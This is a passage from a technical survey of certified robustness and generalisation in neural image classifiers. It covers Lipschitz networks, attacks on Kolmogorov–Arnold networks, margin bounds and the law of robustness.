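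Some of the highest figures for smoothing use a distance other than Euclidean. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 86.1% on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5. This radius covers only changes whose absolute values add up to at most 0.5, a small part of those within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. For Euclidean distance, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) counts both smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the state of the art.

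### Is the loss of accuracy inevitable?

Certified networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, and it is tempting to conclude that robustness and accuracy conflict. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that they need not. As Huster and colleagues also showed, well-separated classes allow a function that is both accurate and smooth. If examples of two classes are always at least $2r$ apart, one such function is

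$$f(x)=\frac{\text{distance to the negative class}-\text{distance to the positive class}}{2r} .$$

Each distance changes by no more than $x$ moves, so $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. At a positive example the first distance is at least $2r$ and the second is zero, so the score is at least 1. The classifier is therefore correct on every example and at all points within a distance $r$ of one. If the classes overlap, the argument fails, and accuracy and robustness can conflict.

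But the formula requires the distance to every possible example of each class, and a learner sees only a finite sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a problem where this limitation is decisive. Every input except the last is randomly 1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of those inputs. The last input is the label times a tiny number $\delta$.

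An ordinary learner reads the label from the last input and is always right on unperturbed data. An attacker can erase that input with a change of size $\delta$, and the learner must then have learned the arbitrary function that gives the label from the other inputs. With $n$ training examples and about $\log_2 n+7$ inputs, the examples cover at most 1/64 of the possible combinations. Averaged over all such functions, the learner's predictions on the rest are no better than chance, so its robust accuracy stays below 51%. A smooth and perfectly accurate classifier still exists, because examples of different classes are at least 2 apart.

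CIFAR-10 somewhat resembles this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified about 85% of the test images correctly from what remained. Small perturbations can overwrite such faint signals, so a robust classifier cannot rely on them.

It therefore needs more data. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy at radius 0.141. This gain cannot continue indefinitely, and synthetic images improve accuracy less. Adding four million of them enlarged the training set about 80-fold (more than six doublings) but raised BRONet's certified accuracy by only 7.7 points.

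Huster and colleagues attributed the small certified radii of networks in 2018 to underfitting. Prach and Lampert's newer networks do not underfit CIFAR-10. A 1-Lipschitz network trained for 3,000 passes through the data reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. Prach and Lampert also trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture to either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy by changing only the loss.

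Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt eventually lowered its certified accuracy, but adding synthetic images stopped the decline. On ImageNet, which has far more training images, larger networks kept improving. The evidence suggests that limited data is the main obstacle on CIFAR-10, while network size still matters on ImageNet.

### Attacks on networks with learned activations

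Almost all the networks above have fixed activations. Most attack results for learned activations concern Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. In *KAN-Robust-Bench*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) tested three image classifiers that combine learned splines with other common components. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent, an attack that changes the image in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss. The attack ran from three starting points and could change every pixel value by up to 8 grey levels.

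| Defence | KAN-Mixers | KANICE | PoolKANNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial training | 41.4% | 37.3% | 54.6% |
| Randomised smoothing | 25.4% | 34.9% | 11.4% |
| Interval bounds | 9.0% | 11.6% | 16.3% |

The last defence computes the range of values that each neuron can take when the input varies within given limits, and trains the network to score the correct class highest for every input within those limits. Without a defence, all three networks misclassify almost all perturbed images, although they classify 76% to 86% of unaltered images correctly. Learned activations therefore do not make a network robust by themselves. Adversarial training helps most. The smoothing row may overstate how well that defence works, because Meymani and Razavi-Far computed the perturbations from the network without smoothing.

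Two other benchmark results deserve caution. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, between 21% and 31% of the CIFAR-10 predictions survived. The listed settings put no limit on the size of the change, so survival probably means the search failed. The smoothing certificates use only 64 noisy copies per image, with $\sigma=0.25$. Even if all 64 copies get the same label, they support a radius of only about 0.32 at 99.9% confidence, but the reported average for PoolKANNeXt is 1.18.

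The benchmark includes no network with fixed activations, and the earlier studies that Meymani and Razavi-Far summarise reached conflicting results. On MNIST, one study found a Kolmogorov–Arnold network more vulnerable than a conventional one. Another found convolutional Kolmogorov–Arnold networks generally more robust than conventional networks of similar size. A study of time series also found learned splines more robust and attributed this to their lower Lipschitz constant. GloroKAN, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network with robustness certificates, was less robust than an adversarially trained one.

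None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a BV(2) penalty. Aziznejad and colleagues trained with the penalty but ran no attacks. Ducotterd and colleagues penalised TV(2), but in networks whose slopes already had a hard limit, and Meymani and Razavi-Far did not use the penalty. A direct test would be to train the same network with several penalty strengths, attack each version at the same Euclidean radius, and report the margins and the attack results.

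## Sensitivity and generalisation

A trained network usually has a lower error rate on its training examples than on new examples from the same source, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. If a network misclassifies 1% of its training images and 8% of new ones, the gap is 7 percentage points. Low sensitivity should narrow the gap, because a function that changes slowly cannot have a separate spike at every training example. It is difficult, however, to turn this intuition into a bound small enough to be useful.

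### Covering the input space

If a new input lies within distance $r$ of a training input, the outputs of an $L$-Lipschitz network at the two points differ by at most $Lr$. A network that classifies the training input correctly by a clear margin therefore also classifies the new input correctly, provided both have the same label. To guarantee this everywhere, the training examples have to cover the input space. The unit cube in $d$ dimensions contains $s^{-d}$ cells of side $s$, so $n$ examples can at best cover cells of side $n^{-1/d}$. A bound based on this argument shrinks at the rate $L\,n^{-1/d}$.

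In two dimensions, 10,000 examples give cells of side 0.01. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, with $d=784$, the side is 0.986, so each cell spans almost the full width of the cube. Halving the side would take $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, times as many images.

Real images occupy only a small part of the cube. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites estimates that put the effective dimension of MNIST slightly above 10. In ten dimensions the side is 0.33, but halving it still takes 1,024 times as many images.

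Counting functions leads to the same problem. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, place a grid on a ball of radius $B$ in $r$ dimensions and allow finitely many heights at each grid point. This gives a finite list of functions that approximates every $L$-Lipschitz function with a given value at zero to within $\varepsilon$. The logarithm of the length of the list is at most

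$$\Bigl(1+\frac{8BL}{\varepsilon}\Bigr)^{r}\log\frac{8BL}{\varepsilon} .$$

The dimension again appears in the exponent, so a useful bound for images has to rely on more than the Lipschitz constant, such as the fact that the function is a network with limited weights.

### The margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove a bound of this kind. Let $A_i$ be the weight matrices, $\rho_i$ the Lipschitz constant of the activations in layer $i$, and $B$ the largest length of an input. In its simplest form, the theorem says that for every margin $\gamma>0$, with high probability,

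$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{share of training examples with margin}\le\gamma\;+\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\,R}{\gamma\sqrt n}\right),$$

$$R=\Bigl(\prod_i\rho_i\|A_i\|_2\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i\Bigl(\frac{\|A_i\|_{\text{rows}}}{\|A_i\|_2}\Bigr)^{2/3}\Bigr)^{3/2}.$$

The margin of a training example is the score of its correct class minus the highest other score. $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, and the formula omits a small term for the confidence level. The first bracket in $R$ is the layer-product bound. In the second, $\|A_i\|_{\text{rows}}$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $A_i$, so this factor grows when many neurons have large weights. The rate in $n$ is $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the dimension.

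As in a certified radius, only the ratio of margin to sensitivity matters. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that this normalisation is critical for a valid bound. Without it, scaling up the weights could make the bound arbitrarily small.

The Lipschitz constant enters the bound because Bartlett and colleagues' proof replaces each weight matrix with a nearby one from a finite list. Each replacement causes a small error in that layer's output, which the later layers can amplify by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. The bound therefore depends on sensitivity to changes in the hidden layers rather than in the input, but the product of all the layers' Lipschitz constants limits both kinds of sensitivity.

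We can try the formula on the five orthogonal layers of 100 ReLUs, whose layer-product bound is 1. Each matrix has 100 rows of length 1, so the second bracket equals $5^{3/2}\cdot100\approx1{,}118$. With inputs of length 1, a margin of 0.5 and 60,000 examples, the complexity term is

$$\frac{1{,}118}{0.5\cdot\sqrt{60{,}000}}\approx9.1 ,$$

before any constants or logarithms. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is empty even for a network that amplifies nothing. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would take about 500 million examples.

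The bound is better at ranking tasks by difficulty. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The layer product was larger for random labels and tracked the generalisation gap closely until the gap levelled off, but then kept growing. Dividing by the margins removed this growth. The normalised margins were largest for MNIST and smaller for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 they were about as small as for CIFAR-10 with random labels, which fits the high test error on CIFAR-100. Weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins.

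### Counting the activations as well

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues applies to activations that are fixed before training. If their shapes are also learned, the bound must account for all the shapes they could take.

A single neuron with weight 1 and a fixed activation computes only one function of inputs between −1 and 1. If the activation is learned and its slope is at most 20, the neuron can fit 201 alternating labels at evenly spaced inputs by alternating between 0.1 and −0.1. That curve has a TV(2) of 7,960, because its slope changes by 40 at each of 199 corners.

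A limit of 20 on the BV(2) norm is much stricter. For $k$ evenly spaced points and heights of $\pm\gamma$, the alternating curve needs

$$\mathrm{TV}^{(2)}=2\gamma(k-1)(k-2) .$$

With $\gamma=0.1$ this allows only 11 points, even if they are unevenly spaced. Doubling the limit on the slope roughly doubles the number of alternations, whereas doubling the limit on the norm multiplies it by only about $\sqrt2$. The looseness of the BV(2) norm as a bound on slope is therefore an advantage here, because the norm also penalises wiggles that leave the steepest slope unchanged.

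Magen and Shamir prove a bound that covers learned activations in full. They consider all functions $\psi(Wx)$ in which $W$ has a Frobenius norm of at most $B$ and $\psi$ is any $L$-Lipschitz function with a given value at zero. A network with learned activations has this form if $W$ is its first weight matrix and $\psi$ is everything after it. (If the value at zero varies within fixed limits, this adds only a term of order $1/\sqrt n$.) BV(2) norms limit the slopes, so $L$ is finite. For inputs of length at most 1, the gap is of order $\varepsilon$ once

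$$n\ge\Bigl(\frac{LB}{\varepsilon}\Bigr)^{cL^2B^2/\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant $c$. Width, depth and the number of knots do not appear, because a matrix of Frobenius norm $B$ has at most $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ singular values above $\varepsilon$, and the other directions hardly matter. But with $L=B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the required number of examples is $10^{100c}$. Magen and Shamir also show that exponential growth is unavoidable for general $\psi$. For activations that act on single neurons and stay fixed, they get a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms, with a product of Frobenius norms in front.

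*Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, the July 2026 theory of Nakhleh and Nowak, offers a better approach. Its central quantity for a ReLU network is the path norm, which is the product of the absolute weights along each path from input to output, summed over all paths. Nakhleh and Nowak bound the Rademacher complexity of the class of networks with a limited path norm. This complexity measures how well networks in the class can match random labels of 1 and −1. In many cases, their bounds grow only mildly with depth and do not depend on width.

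Each of their spaces has one fixed activation, but the ReLU space also contains networks with learned splines, since a spline is a sum of ReLUs plus a straight line. Each path through a spline neuron splits into one path per knot, with weights $a_k$, and the sum of the $|a_k|$ is the spline's TV(2). The line and the positions of the knots add further terms. For inputs of length at most 1 and suitable limits on the first layer, an activation with BV(2) norm $\beta$ turns a signal of norm $s$ into one of norm at most $5\beta s+\beta$. Applying this layer by layer bounds the norm of the whole network, however many knots the splines have. This bound is still a product over layers, so it can be very large for deep networks.

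Nakhleh and Nowak also find that depth adds little once the path norm is limited. For ReLU networks with a single input, depth enlarges the set of functions by at most a constant factor, and in any dimension the networks cannot oscillate rapidly along any direction. Composing absolute values repeatedly can produce a rapid zigzag only because the path norm doubles with every layer.

Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, treats general fixed activations. Each layer multiplies the bound by the activation's steepest slope for tanh and the ReLU family, and by three times that slope for an arbitrary activation. Over ten layers, the factors of 3 alone multiply the bound by 59,049. Truong reports informative bounds for convolutional networks on MNIST, but only when the number of classes is small.

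### The law of robustness

The results so far ask how well a network with low sensitivity generalises. Bubeck and Sellke ask how large a network must be to have low sensitivity after fitting noisy data. Suppose the labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise with variance $\nu^2$, which no function of the input can predict. If a network with $p$ parameters reaches a mean squared training error of $\nu^2-\varepsilon$ or less, then with high probability

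$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithms. They call this the law of robustness. It requires parameters of limited size, on which the network's output depends smoothly enough, and a dimension that is large compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$. It also requires inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every Lipschitz function is nearly constant on most of them:

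$$\Pr\bigl(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\bigr)\le2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)} .$$

Gaussian inputs and points on a sphere satisfy this when scaled to a length of about 1.

If the labels are randomly 1 or −1, a fixed $L$-Lipschitz function fits all $n$ of them exactly with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, because it cannot be near 1 on one large part of the inputs and near −1 on another. Among $N$ such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$. This bound is tiny unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/\log N}$, where $\log N$ is roughly $p$ for a network with $p$ parameters.

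For MNIST, $nd$ is about 47 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with 60,000 parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 28 to fit the data. This minimum falls to 6.9 with a million parameters and reaches 1 only with 47 million. A network therefore needs about $nd$ parameters to fit the data smoothly, though about $n$ are enough to fit them at all.

The constants weaken this bound considerably. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives an explicit version with a factor of $\varepsilon/512$. For a million parameters and $\varepsilon=1$, this lowers the proven minimum Lipschitz constant from 6.9 to about 0.013. Fitting just two points with opposite labels at a typical distance of $\sqrt2$ already requires a constant of at least 1.41, and the explicit law improves on that only if $nd/p$ exceeds about 500,000. The law therefore shows how the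 requirement scales, but gives no useful bound for MNIST networks.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the scaling law with real networks, a comparison they call highly speculative. For MNIST with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law suggests $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% near 200,000 parameters and reached 95% near 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. The largest LipNeXt has 2 billion, which is below that range.

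In the law, the parameters of learned activations count towards the total number of parameters $p$. For a network with 100 hidden neurons on MNIST images, giving each neuron a spline with up to 21 knots at fixed positions raises $p$ from 78,600 to 80,900, which lowers $\sqrt{nd/p}$ only from 24.5 to 24.1.

The number of knots matters more when the weights can be arbitrarily large. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proves a law for piecewise-linear functions of this type in which $n/(k+1)$ replaces $nd/p$, up to a logarithm, where $k$ is the number of hyperplanes along which the function bends. Each knot of each neuron can add one such hyperplane. The square root of $n/(k+1)$ is 24.4 with 100 ReLUs and 5.3 with 2,100 knots. The proof uses the fact that the slope of an $L$-Lipschitz function can jump by at most $2L$ at a bend, however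 large the weights are. A TV(2) penalty removes knots, so it raises the law's lower bound on the sensitivity of a network that fits noise.

The law can fail when the activation is unrestricted. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter and a single, very complicated activation, which stores a separate function for every possible pattern of labels. In 100 dimensions, this network can fit three quarters of about $10^{28}$ random labels with a Lipschitz constant of order 1,000, whereas the law would require about $10^{15}$ for a network with one parameter. The activation is fixed, but its shape holds the information that the parameters would otherwise hold. In BV(2), every stored function that bends adds to the norm.

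The law of robustness also depends on the input distribution. Peter shows that it holds for distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, but the full bound requires $p$ times a logarithmic factor to be at most about $61n$. A smooth fit with $p\approx nd$ violates this condition when $d$ is large, and for some of these distributions the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is then weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the isoperimetry assumption for bounded inputs and proves a lower bound of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor of $\sqrt d$. It also proves a lower bound of order $\varepsilon\,n^{1/d}$ that holds however many parameters the function has, where $n^{1/d}$ is the reciprocal of the covering rate. For MNIST, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.014.

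The law does not guarantee that a large network will be smooth. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stays non-robust however many parameters it has. The law also does not apply if training stops before the error drops below the noise level.

Bubeck and Sellke do derive a generalisation bound from the same argument, and it uses the true Lipschitz constant instead of the layer product. For networks that are $L$-Lipschitz and have outputs between −1 and 1, the main term is

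$$L\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}} ,$$

again up to constants and logarithms. For the spline network above with $L=1$, this is 0.04, while the usual parameter-counting term $\sqrt{p/n}$ is 1.16. This is the clearest theoretical case for low sensitivity, and it includes learned activations as long as their coefficients count as parameters. It still relies on isoperimetry, which nobody can check for real images.

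### Measured sensitivity and test error

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured sensitivity in ordinary networks with no explicit limit on it. They bounded the Lipschitz constant from above by the layer product and from below by the largest gradient norm on the training examples. In a problem with two inputs, the lower bound was 136 and the upper bound 389, and a dense search of the input square found a gradient norm of 144. They could not search larger networks as thoroughly, but testing extra points between the training examples raised the lower bound only slightly.

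For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The layer product was around $10^{27}$ even before training. If we put that number into the bound of Bartlett and colleagues with a margin of 10 and ignore every other factor, the bound drops below 1 only after $10^{52}$ examples.

Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. Test loss rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell as they became wider, a pattern called double descent. The upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant rose and fell with the test loss. Wide networks therefore seem to fit the data more smoothly, which the law of robustness allows.

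But in other measurements from the same work, low sensitivity did not go with good generalisation. Sensitivity grows throughout training. In a small fully connected network the lower bound increased 63-fold, so the network was least sensitive before it had learned anything. Khromov and Singh also shuffled increasing fractions of the CIFAR-10 labels. The measured constant first rose, because the network had to memorise the shuffled labels. Beyond a certain amount of noise it fell again, because the network could no longer fit the labels and instead learned a flatter function, which had low sensitivity but predicted badly.

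Low sensitivity and good generalisation can also have a common cause. An easy task with clean labels allows a smooth fit and a low test error, and random labels prevent both. The correlation between sensitivity and generalisation that Bartlett and colleagues found when comparing true with random labels would appear even if sensitivity had no effect on generalisation.

Experiments that change sensitivity directly are a better test of whether it affects generalisation, but their results are mixed. Khromov and Singh report that an explicit Lipschitz penalty reduced the double-descent peak in both the test loss and the Lipschitz bounds. This is evidence for a causal effect where networks overfit, though such a penalty changes more than sensitivity. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Chiron and colleagues, tighter Lipschitz limits lowered ordinary test accuracy, and in the disc experiment a stronger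 BV(2) penalty did not noticeably improve accuracy. Reducing sensitivity helps networks that would otherwise fit noise, but for other networks it mostly lowers accuracy.

### Generalising robustness

Ordinary generalisation means predicting accurately on new inputs. Robust generalisation also requires those predictions to hold when the inputs are perturbed. A network can achieve ordinary generalisation without robust generalisation, as the unlimited network of Chiron and colleagues did.

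For a network with a Lipschitz bound $L$ fixed in advance, one formula covers both. A correct prediction has a certified radius of at least $r$ if its margin exceeds $\sqrt2Lr$. The proof of Bartlett and colleagues still works if we raise the margin threshold by this amount, so the share of new inputs without a correct certified prediction is at most

$$\text{share of training examples with margin}\le\gamma+\sqrt2Lr\;+\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\,R}{\gamma\sqrt n}\right).$$

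The complexity term is unchanged. Only the training margins have to be larger.

In practice, however, large training margins are not enough for good generalisation. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network had them but still did much worse on new images than on its training images. The complexity term allows this gap, and a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not make that term small.

In theory, robustness can also require more examples than accuracy. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* cites a 2018 result for classes drawn from Gaussian distributions, where robustness in $\ell_\infty$ distance requires a factor of order $\sqrt d$ more examples. The law of robustness relates sensitivity to training error and does not cover new inputs, so it does not determine how many examples real images require. Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between training error, worst-case sensitivity and robust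 test error as an open problem.
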